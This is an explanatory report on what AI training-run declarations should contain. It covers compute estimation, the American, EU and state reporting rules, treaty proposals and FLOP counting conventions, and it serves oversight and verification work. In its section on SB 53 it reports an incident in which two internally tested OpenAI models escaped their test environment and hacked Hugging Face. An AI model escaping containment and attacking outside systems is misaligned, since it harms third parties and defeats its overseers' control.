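# Required contents of an AI training-run declaration

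## What is a training-run declaration, and what is it for?

A training-run declaration is a description of a large AI training run that an AI developer, or a state on behalf of developers in its territory, gives to a government or international body that will check it. It may cover the amount of computation, the number and location of the chips, the dates, the data, the model's design and its test results. Its purpose is to provide specific claims about how a company or country is using its computers, so that others can check them against the evidence. Self-reporting does not remove the need for outside oversight, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

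A declaration can also give governments advance warning of a powerful new model. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, recalls that governments used to learn of such models from the companies' own blog posts. If they know before the run starts, public testing institutes can keep staff free for when the model is ready, and cyber agencies can help protect it from theft.

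### What happens in a training run

The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. Training sets those numbers. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network text in pieces called tokens, each about three quarters of a word, and has it predict the next one. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the network can write grammatical prose and working code, and state many facts.

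Pre-training usually takes the most data and computation of any stage, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes. In post-training, which follows, the developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers and applies reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent.

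The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one addition or multiplication. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that Grok 4, which it lists as the largest known run, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them at 40% of that peak (a utilisation of 40%). Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so a run of Grok 4's size would take them a little under five months. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, gives two to six months as typical. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions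 of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A project of that size needs buildings, electricity and staff, which is a large part of why people think a verifier could check it.

It is not obvious where a training run begins and ends. Article II of the draft treaty that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* counts any computation that optimises a model's parameters, and expressly includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek devoted about 20% of the computation for its R1 model to post-training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training and to extra computation when people use models. A developer that declared only its pre-training could therefore give a correct figure and still leave out much of what made the model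 capable.

### Who declares, to whom and when

Within a single country or bloc, the company makes the declaration and a public authority checks it. For example, a developer notifies the European Commission that a model has passed the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act. The authority can usually demand documents and punish the company for lying.

In international verification, a government may make the declaration itself, after gathering the facts from its companies, and it may have reasons to help them hide something. The verifier may be a rival government, as when the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's weapons, or a third party like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state may have to show its own compliance while checking everyone else's. They also judge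 that spying and satellites reveal a country's computing in broad outline but don't reliably show what its chips compute. So a foreign verifier depends on declarations more than a domestic regulator does, and has less reason to believe them.

The UN board describes an arrangement that also involves the company renting out the chips. The developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the chip company would confirm the notice before granting access. This helps only where the developer and the chip owner are different companies, or at least have different interests.

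The date of a declaration matters as much as its author, because a developer knows different things at different times. According to Erben and colleagues, three to twelve months before training the developer has design concepts, an approximate parameter count and an upper limit on the available computing power. In the last days or weeks before training starts, it has finished its small-scale experiments and committed the chips, so it can forecast the compute total with some confidence. It knows the exact total only after the run, when a regulator can no longer prevent anything. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend several notices: one when the developer has settled how much computing power to commit, a fuller one when training ends, and another when the model is final.

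If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article IV* adds reporting during the run. Before any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP started, a state would report it to a new international body, hand over the training code and a FLOP estimate, and give the body's staff supervised access to the data. The body would approve a list of small changes in advance, and the state would report each one if and when the developer made it. The body could also ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through the run. The run could go ahead if the body did not respond within 30 days, unless the body had said it needed longer.

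A wrong forecast should be treated differently from a wrong final account. Chips fail, and a developer may prolong a run that is going well, so an honest forecast can miss by a wide margin. The developer explains the difference in updates. Only honest measurement error excuses a wrong figure in the final account. The forecast is still useful after the run. Belfield suggests comparing it with what the developer later did, for instance whether outside testers got the number of weeks they were promised. This sequence of forecast, updates and final account assumes that a run has a start and a finish. Erben and colleagues warn that some developers may be moving towards continuous training, where computation accumulates on one model with no clear boundary, and a verifier would then need reports at fixed intervals or at fixed amounts of added compute.

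### Four things a verifier has to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the policy institute RAND, gives the most careful account of what it takes to check a declaration. It considers uses of AI chips on the scale of thousands of chips over several months. Organisations would declare the large clusters of chips they own and what they use them for. The verifier then has four subgoals. An imaginary treaty that forbids training on the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses can illustrate all four.

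The verifier must establish that the state has described its declared uses accurately. A state might say that a cluster trained a certain model on a certain dataset when the real dataset also contained the forbidden sequences. The verifier must separately establish that the uses, as described, comply with the rules, since a state could openly list the sequences among thousands of other files and hope that nobody notices them. The verifier must also check that the declared clusters have no undeclared uses, such as a second model trained on the same chips in a quiet month, and that there are no hidden clusters, where a state could train any model without declaring it.

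If every declared use complies and there are no undeclared uses, then every use complies. Baker and colleagues started from the IAEA's practice of asking whether a state's nuclear declarations are "correct" and "complete", and the same two properties matter here. A declaration is correct, or accurate, if what the developer or state declared is true, and complete if the developer or state left out nothing it had to declare.

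A declaration can be accurate but incomplete. Imagine a treaty that requires states to declare every training run above 10^25 FLOP. A state declares a site with 20,000 chips and a 60-day run there that used 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Inspectors count the chips, examine the records, repeat a few stretches of the training and find that every figure is right. For the next 120 days, the same chips train a second model with twice the computation, and the state never declares it. Checking the declared entries would not reveal the second run, because the evidence for it lies in the four months that the declaration does not cover.

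To close that gap the verifier needs an account of everything the chips did, and large developers do many things with them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) divides the computing of the biggest developers among research, training and inference, which means running a finished model for its users. A declared run accounts for only part of that. Nor can the verifier wave the rest through as inference, for as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) observes, most chips that run AI models can also train them. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advocates an international halt to the most dangerous AI development.)

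Hidden clusters are harder still, since there may be no declared site to start from. It is difficult to conceal 100,000 chips in one place, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how progress in distributed training could let a developer spread them over 20 data centres with 5,000 in each. This is a forecast, as large runs have mostly used one site or a few. Harack and colleagues nonetheless use it as a deliberately pessimistic assumption in their analysis.

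A cheat needs only one way to avoid detection. If a verifier would catch a false entry 95 times in 100 but a hidden cluster only 20 times, a sensible cheat builds the hidden cluster, and the whole system's chance of detecting cheating is near 20%. Baker and colleagues make this argument in general terms, with two qualifications. The violation that is easiest to hide may also be very expensive, which pushes some cheats towards riskier ones. A state could also combine several violations, each too small for its own check to catch. To guard against such combinations, they suggest that the verifier could look for violations half as large in each category as the one it is ultimately worried about.

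This framework is untested. It draws on the literature and 18 expert interviews, and the paper acknowledges that many of the technologies it would rely on do not yet exist or have not faced a determined adversary. The decomposition still holds up, and it shows what a declaration of a single run can achieve alone. Such a declaration bears directly on accuracy and compliance, but it can only contribute to completeness, by accounting for some of the chips for some of the time.

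### The contents depend on the rule

The entries a training-run declaration needs depend on which rule the verifier is checking, so the rule has to be settled first. Baker and colleagues conclude that if the rule caps how much computing power a state may *own*, the state need only declare its clusters, and the verifier need only look for hidden ones. A training-run declaration would then disclose information the verifier doesn't need, because what the chips compute doesn't affect compliance.

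Article IV of the draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. To enforce this cap, the verifier needs each run's total compute and enough detail about hardware and dates to check that total. It also needs to know which earlier model, if any, the run started from. Otherwise a developer could train a model to just under the limit, stop, and declare the continuation as a new run. The treaty partly addresses this by setting a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. The subject matter of the training text does not affect whether a run complies with the cap.

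If the rule bans certain data, the priorities are nearly reversed. A FLOP total cannot show whether the dataset included virus sequences, so the declaration has to describe the data or give the verifier some way to examine it. Even then, a few forbidden files could be missed, because training on them takes very little computation. Baker and colleagues caution that methods designed for large-scale computing might confirm that 90% of the training data obeys a rule but not that all of it does.

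To check compliance with a duty to test, the verifier needs to know which model was tested, which tests were run, when, and with what results. It also needs some assurance that the developer went on to use the same model. Accurate declarations are enough if the duty concerns one named model, but completeness matters again if it covers every model above a certain size, because a developer with something to hide would leave the untested model out of its declarations. Rules on training methods require the declaration to describe the method as well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that runs above a monitored threshold use only techniques on an approved list, which no one could check without knowing the training method in some detail.

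*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that totals such as a model's training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, are not sufficient against covert development. That seems right for rules about data, methods or testing, even though totals are compact and reveal little. The argument is weaker for a simple FLOP cap, which limits the total itself, although the verifier still has to establish that the total is true and that there are no other runs. Under any rule, as Baker and colleagues caution, proving that a model used fewer than a certain number of operations does not prove that it is safe.

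### What an entry is worth and what it costs

For each possible entry, the questions are what a verifier can check with it and how disclosing it would harm the developer. Belfield assesses the items on his own list in much the same way, weighing the public benefit of each against the commercial harm and the security risk.

A company about to spend months on a training run already knows when, where and how it will carry it out, as Belfield points out, so writing a declaration takes a tiny fraction of the budget. The serious drawback is what other people can learn from it. Competitors can use the compute total to estimate what the model cost and how capable it will be, and the dates to guess when it will be released. Details of the data may expose a source that rivals had not thought of, or give a copyright holder grounds for a lawsuit.

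The openness that would prove a state's compliance may also leave it less secure, a conflict that Harack and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff. Specialists disagree about where it is worst. Baker and colleagues consider declarations of *use* the sensitive ones, because in their scheme these contain the weights and the algorithms, and they propose that verifiers check them by technical means that keep the contents confidential. They worry less about lists of data centres, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. The UN board is more cautious, and considers the tradeoff most acute where basic facts like location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information. The risk depends largely on who receives the entry. A foreign military could use a data centre's address to target it, while the company's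 own government would learn little from the address because it probably granted the planning permission.

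## What do present laws and proposals ask developers to declare?

Since 2023, several governments and researchers have drawn up lists of what AI developers should report. Some lists cover the training run, including its size, dates, chips and data, while others cover only the model that the developer later releases. The American federal rules of 2023 and 2024 dealt with runs, but they either no longer apply or never took effect. The EU's AI Act requires many facts about the run, mostly in documents that the developer keeps and hands over on request. The newer laws of California, New York and Illinois require hardly any.

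### The American rules of 2023 and 2024

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Under the order (Federal Register, 2023), companies that were developing powerful models, or showed an intent to, had to keep the government informed of their ongoing and planned training, who owned and held the weights, and how they protected the training process and the weights against theft and sabotage. They also had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail or misbehave. Anyone who acquired, built or held a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

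The order's provisional thresholds covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data consisted mainly of biological sequences. They also covered any cluster of machines that sat in one data centre and had a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations a second.

A developer could cross the threshold for reporting a training run without crossing the one for reporting a cluster. A hundred thousand chips that each peak at 10^15 operations a second just reach the cluster threshold, and at 40% utilisation they would take about 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. Half as many chips would fall below the cluster threshold and take about 58 days. The company would then have to report the run, but nobody would have to report the cluster, so the government would not automatically learn where the training took place.

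The following September, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a procedure for collecting the reports (Federal Register, 2024). Each quarter, a company would email BIS to identify any run above 10^26 operations or any large cluster it planned for the next six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October. BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

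The questions had to cover the order's topics and could go beyond them. The draft did not list the compute total, the dataset or the architecture as entries, but BIS could have asked about them because the phrase "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training is broad enough to include all three. BIS would have sent the questions to each company separately, and the draft does not show what a finished declaration would have looked like.

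BIS justified the reports as a survey of the defence industry under the Defense Production Act. It wanted to know which models military suppliers could rely on and what adversaries might do with such models. That is probably why the list focuses on security and test results and includes few of the facts needed to recompute the size of a run.

The draft sensibly would have required a company that had once reported a run or a cluster to affirm, in each of the next seven quarters, that it had nothing new to report. Leaving out a run would then mean making a false statement, which is easier to punish than a failure to report. BIS also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Otherwise, a developer could count the pair as one and halve its total.

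A separate proposal from January 2024 came closest to a training-run declaration. The Commerce Department (2024) would have required American cloud companies to file a report within 15 days when a foreign customer arranged to use their machines to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks. The report would give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and completion dates, the type of AI chip, the arrangements for protecting the weights and any serious security breaches in the past four years. It would also name the customer and its ultimate owner, and list the means of payment and the internet addresses from which the customer managed the account.

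A cloud company can supply several of these facts from its own logs and bills, without relying on the customer's word. The draft allowed for the possibility that the company might not know at the outset that the model would be large enough to report. In one example, a model that starts out too small to count turns out during training to meet the conditions, and the duty to report begins then. Whoever filed the report would have to certify it as "true, correct, and complete", and wilful violations carried a maximum of 20 years in prison.

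President Trump rescinded Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes. The September 2024 rule had depended on that order, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as not finalised in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The order had also instructed the Commerce Department to propose the cloud rule. BIS did collect one round of answers through a compulsory survey it sent to companies in January 2024.

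Federal oversight of new models is now formally voluntary. The Congressional Research Service says a June 2026 order expands voluntary oversight without requiring licences or clearance. The White House finalised a framework for testing models in August but has not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders can't tell whether it calls for any information about training. AI companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, in September 2026. The deadlines that Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, cover internal safety teams, outside auditors and minimum standards for internal controls, but not descriptions of training runs.

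### Laws in Europe and the American states

The EU's AI Act requires both a short notice and a long file of documentation. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice can therefore arrive before training ends, but it only has to include the information showing that the model has passed or will pass the threshold. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American figure.

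The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* specifies the contents of the technical documentation. The developer must record the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training methods, and the reasons for the main design choices. It must also describe the type and origin of the data, how it obtained, selected and cleaned them, and the number of data points. It must state the computational resources used, for instance in FLOP, along with the training time and energy consumption. The Act normally classes a model as posing systemic risk if it passes the compute threshold. Developers of models classed this way must add their evaluation results and a description of any adversarial testing.

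Annex XI requires more information about how a developer made a model than any other law considered here, but not enough for a verifier to check the compute figure. It does not require the number of chips or the location of the data centre, and "training time" need not include calendar dates. The energy figure is not always independent evidence, because a developer who does not know the energy consumption may work it out from the computational resources. The two entries will then agree even if both are wrong. The developer keeps the documentation up to date and supplies it only when the Commission's AI Office or a national authority requests it.

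The American state laws use compute to determine which models they cover, but largely do not require developers to report it. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the first of these laws, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The act defines a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer has to add up these operations to know whether the law applies to it, but the law does not require it to report the total.

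The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. The report gives the developer's website and a means of contact, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. These companies must separately publish a framework that describes how they manage such risks and protect unreleased weights. All these documents together might describe the model's dangers in some detail without stating when, where or on what data the developer trained it.

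Models that a company keeps for its own use face lighter requirements. The transparency report is due only on release, and giving outsiders the model mainly for testing doesn't count as release. Before release, a large developer normally sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use.

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without triggering any disclosure rule. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI then asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The request concerns monitoring for serious incidents and better security during development. If California agreed, the state would learn more about what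 goes wrong during training, but there could still be no record of the size or dates of a run without incidents.

New York and Illinois have followed California closely. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three states' laws substantially harmonised. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the items in the Illinois transparency report all concern the released model and its developer. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act in March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

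New York and Illinois also require a filing before development, but it in effect registers the company rather than declaring a training run. In New York, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* lists the contents as the company's identity and contact information, plus ownership details if it is privately or closely held. The company renews the statement every two years, whatever it trains in between. Illinois has a similar requirement taking effect on the same date, according to the law firm Clark Hill.

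In New York, the department may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so it could perhaps add facts about runs by regulation. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. The auditors will assess whether a company substantially complies with the law, but the law gives them no compute figure or training dates to confirm.

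Suppose an American company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP from March to July 2027, uses it internally through the autumn and releases it in December. Under the abandoned BIS rule, the company would have had to report the run in its October 2026 notice, five months before training began. Under the state laws, New York and Illinois will know in advance that the company exists and who runs it. California will receive summaries of the company's internal risk assessments, if it makes any, and the public will learn the release date in December. If the company plans to sell the model in Europe, it will also have to tell the Commission that the model has passed 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission can ask for other information about it.

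### What the proposals would add

Belfield starts from a promise that sixteen companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, to assess the risks of their models "before and during training", and asks what they should share before training begins. There are eight items on the resulting list:

- the expected start and end dates;
- the expected compute, in FLOP;
- a description of the pre-training data, such as how much biological sequence data they contain and what the company has done to keep out poisoned data;
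- the expected capability level, and whether it will approach a risk threshold;
- how the company will monitor capabilities and risks during training;
- the location, ownership, main energy source and total computing power of each cluster;
- physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures;
- who will test the model, inside and outside the company, with what resources and for how many weeks.

Half of these items concern plans and predictions about risk, which a regulator can use without inspecting any chips. Belfield includes the monitoring plan because developers can't fully predict a model's capabilities from compute and data, and regulators need some assurance that developers are watching for surprises. The list includes the cluster's owner because somebody has to answer follow-up questions. A company might tell the public only that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and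 tell its government which of RAND's five security levels it has reached. The list omits the architecture, the number of parameters and the training algorithm.

Article IV of the draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let inspectors examine code, data and checkpoints, whereas the other lists mostly call for descriptions. The treaty also applies to far smaller runs, with reporting starting at 10^22 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the American threshold. Because it bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, the declaration is in effect an application for permission.

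Proposals in Congress mostly draw on the state laws. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, would adopt a transparency framework similar to those of California and New York, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported in September on a Senate measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.

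Unlike the older lists, some 2026 proposals cover the role AI itself plays in building new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an October plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, that would require firms to report this role to the federal government. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, announced by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to track how far AI systems research and develop their successors autonomously. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a study of how to put California's law into practice, lists self-improving AI among the challenges the state has yet to meet.

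The argument for such an entry is that the familiar ones would not show the change. If AI agents find a better training algorithm, a second run with the same compute, chips and dates as the first could produce a much more capable model. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), published two months before the October plan, makes a related argument about safety standards: there is no transparency if only the leading companies can tell whether the standards still match what the newest models can do. Choosing what to measure is difficult. A company could report the share of its code that AI wrote, the compute that its research agents used or the number of experiments they ran, and one of these could rise while another stayed flat. These measures also don't describe a single run, so the figure might fit better in a regular report on the company than in a training-run declaration.

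### The lists side by side

The table shows what each list requires under each heading. A dash means the list does not name the entry. "State laws" means California's law and the similar ones in New York and Illinois. The treaty column covers only the article on training runs, since the treaty deals with chips separately.

| Entry | Order 14110 and September 2024 rule | January 2024 cloud rule | EU AI Act, Annex XI | State laws | Belfield | Draft treaty, Article IV |
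|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Owner and holder of the weights | Customer, ultimate owner, payment details | — | Developer's contact details; ownership in New York | Owner of each cluster | — |
| Compute total | Threshold only | Estimate | Yes | Threshold only | Forecast | Estimate |
| Hardware and location | Location and computing power of large clusters | Type of chip | — | — | Location and computing power of each cluster | — |
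| Dates | Plans for the next six months | Expected start and completion | Training time; release date | Release date | Expected start and end | Notice before the run |
| Data | — | — | Type, origin, selection, amount | — | Description | Supervised access |
| Architecture and method | — | "Training practices" | Architecture, parameters, techniques | — | — | Training code |
| Capabilities and test results | Red-team results | — | Evaluation results, for systemic-risk models | Summaries of risk assessments, for large developers | Expected capability level; testing plans | Checkpoints on request |
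| Security | Protection of training and weights | Protection of weights; past breaches | — | General practices, for large developers | Physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures | — |
| Energy | — | — | Consumption | — | Main source | — |

Compute appears in every column, but Order 14110 and the state laws use it to decide who has to report, while the cloud rule, Annex XI, Belfield's list and the treaty require the number itself. A verifier can test a figure of 2 × 10^26 against other evidence but can do little with the fact that a company considers itself covered. California's legislators seem to have noticed this problem. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a given model meets it.

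Capabilities and test results are nearly as common, and security measures appear in most of the American lists. Few lists require start and end dates, the training location, the data or the architecture, and developers guard the last two closely. Only Belfield's list includes the compute total, the dates and the power of the cluster together, which are the minimum needed to work out whether a run of the declared size was physically possible. The cloud rule comes close, but it requires the type of chip and not the number of chips. None of the domestic laws or draft rules has a separate entry for any earlier model the run started from.

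### What the domestic lists lack between rival states

A domestic regulator can manage with brief entries because it can legally compel a company to provide more information. The Defense Production Act, on which BIS relied, allows the government to inspect a company's records and premises and to take sworn testimony, so an official who doubts a figure can demand the logs. A rival state has no such power over a foreign company. A declaration made to a rival state would therefore need to come with a way to check it, such as stored training records or an agreed right to inspect. Among the lists in the table, only the draft treaty provides for this in any detail.

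The domestic lists also miss some of the models that a rival would worry about most. Annex XI applies to models that developers place on the market, and the EU AI Act's definition excludes models still in research or prototyping. California requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a model. The cloud rule covered only foreign customers of American firms. A military laboratory that trained a model on its own chips and never offered it to anyone could fall outside all of these rules. This omission is reasonable in domestic law, because governments have other ways to keep track of their own laboratories, but it would be a major loophole in a treaty.

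These laws and proposals also do little to establish whether a developer has declared all its runs. The American order made a start with its register of large clusters, and the BIS rule added a quarterly statement that there was nothing new to report. Neither would show what the chips in a declared cluster did between declared runs. The European and state lists do not cover clusters.

The domestic lists include some information that is too sensitive for a treaty declaration. BIS asked how companies protected their weights and which dangerous abilities their testers had found, so that the government could help close security gaps and prepare its defences. The same answers would show a rival where the weights are easiest to steal and what the model could do in an attack. A treaty verifier may still need some assurance that a developer has tested a model or secured its weights, but it would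 have to get this without seeing the full reports that a home government can safely read.

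## What does a compute total tell a verifier?

Most rules on large training runs depend on the compute total, the number of FLOP a run used. A developer can calculate it from the size of the model and its data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran.

### Two ways to calculate the total

To process one token, a neural network multiplies each parameter it uses by some number and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per parameter. This is the forward pass, and it ends in a prediction of the next token. In the backward pass, the training algorithm works out how each parameter contributed to the error in that prediction, which takes about four more. Training therefore takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token:

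training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The active parameters are the ones the network uses for any one token. In an ordinary "dense" model, that means all of them.

The calculation from the hardware is:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

The peak speed is the figure on the manufacturer's datasheet, which for Nvidia's H100 chip is close to 10^15 operations a second in the common 16-bit number format. Chips don't sustain that speed in training because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or for earlier steps to finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%.

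In a hypothetical run, a developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 50 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13), or 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer used 50,000 chips for 35 days, each with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, and achieved 40% utilisation. Thirty-five days is about 3 million seconds, so the second formula gives 50,000 × (3 × 10^6) × 10^15 × 0.4, which is also 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

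To show how it reached the first result, the developer has to disclose the size of the model and the dataset, which many companies keep secret. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation partly because hardware figures are usually less sensitive. The method is also simple and works for any training technique, but it can't show what the operations were for. They would still have developers report both estimates, and would compare the geometric mean of the two with the threshold.

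Utilisation is the hardest hardware figure for an outsider to check. With the same chips and dates, the imaginary run would come to 3 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 9 × 10^25 at 60%. Developers commonly calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by six times the active parameters, then dividing by the combined peak speed of the chips. A hardware total that uses this figure will always match the first formula's total, because the utilisation figure was calculated from that formula. To catch false entries by comparing the two totals, a verifier would need a utilisation figure from another source, such as the chips' activity logs.

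### Where the estimates lose accuracy

Erben and colleagues compared the two estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Earlier work they cite found that the estimates differed by a factor of at most about two, even when researchers had to guess some of the inputs. This agreement is close enough to distinguish a run of 10^24 FLOP from one of 10^26, but not to determine whether a run near a threshold exceeds it.

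Part of the error comes from the factor of six, which leaves out most of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which the network relates each token to earlier ones. That computation grows with the length of the text. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with about 5% of the training on passages of 131,000. The simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for this model and a more detailed one gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Erben and colleagues advise using the detailed formula if most of the training is on passages of more than 100,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning on long tasks could well reach that length.

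Sparse models allow a much larger mistake. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks and uses only a few of them for each token. If the imaginary model had 1.6 trillion total parameters and used 200 billion for each token, putting the larger number into the formula would give 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP, eight times the correct figure. The hardware method avoids this problem but has a similar one with number formats. Many chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the formula must use the peak speed for the format the developer used. Where a chip handled several formats at once, Erben and colleagues suggest assuming the smallest, which may overstate the total.

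Recomputation can also make the two estimates differ. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them later. Repeating the whole forward pass would add two operations per parameter to the usual six, raising the imaginary run's total to 8 × 10^25 FLOP. This extra work doesn't make the model better, and a utilisation figure taken from the chips' activity will include it, but one derived from the model won't.

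In reinforcement learning, a model has to produce attempts before it can learn from them. Producing a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per active parameter, but the model may produce far more tokens than it learns from. In an extreme case, AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the moves depended on the state of the program at that moment and would have been little use for training a different one.

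A developer using the first formula would therefore have to report the tokens its model generated as well as the ones it learned from. The hardware formula covers both, as long as the developer includes the chips used only to generate attempts. Utilisation may differ between generation and training, so each stage needs its own utilisation figure.

Generating synthetic data, meaning text that a model writes for use in training, can take nearly as much compute as the training itself. Suppose 10 trillion of the 50 trillion tokens in the imaginary run were synthetic, a model of the same size wrote them, and the developer kept one token in ten. The model would have written 100 trillion tokens at 4 × 10^11 operations each, or 4 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting that work raises the run's total from 6 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

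### Why a declaration must state its counting method

Definitions differ on whether to count the computation used to generate synthetic data. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer who generates 100 private samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. Erben and colleagues, in a study for the Commission's own research centre, would leave out any synthetic data that could be used to train other models, though they acknowledge that the preamble to the AI Act lists synthetic data among the things to count.

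The table compares the two approaches.

| Computation | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | Leave out | Leave out |
| Private synthetic data | Leave out if other models could use it | Count, including discarded samples |
| Public synthetic data | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training a fixed "teacher" model whose answers the new model learns to imitate | Leave out | Leave out |
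| Training existing models that the developer combines into a mixture of experts | Count only the largest | Count all |
| Small contributions | May go unitemised if they total under 20% | No separate exemption |

If a developer built a mixture of experts from ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, Erben and colleagues would put its total at 10^25 FLOP, while the Commission would put it at 10^26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues concede that a developer could exploit their rule to hide computation, but had seen no sign of anyone doing so.

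Both approaches leave out the training of a teacher model, which could use more compute than any other part of development. A developer could use 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a teacher that it never sells, then use the teacher to train a product whose compute total is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. European law applies to models on the market, so the teacher might go unnoticed. A treaty that required a declaration for every large run would cover the teacher separately.

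Very low-precision arithmetic could cause an even wider disagreement. BitNet, a design with one-bit weights, replaces most multiplications with simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the factor of six might fall to 0.16 for such a model, which would cut the imaginary run to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and take it below the European threshold. But they based 0.16 on the energy the operations use, not the number of operations. The Commission wants every operation counted equally whatever its precision, which would presumably keep the factor much closer to six.

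The Commission lets developers choose how to estimate the total, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. They must document the method, assumptions and uncertainty. For a reported 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a 30% margin runs from 4.2 × 10^25 to 7.8 × 10^25, which is between the European threshold of 10^25 and the Californian threshold of 10^26. But a developer that reported 8 × 10^25 could have used 1.04 × 10^26, which is above the Californian threshold, and still be within the margin.

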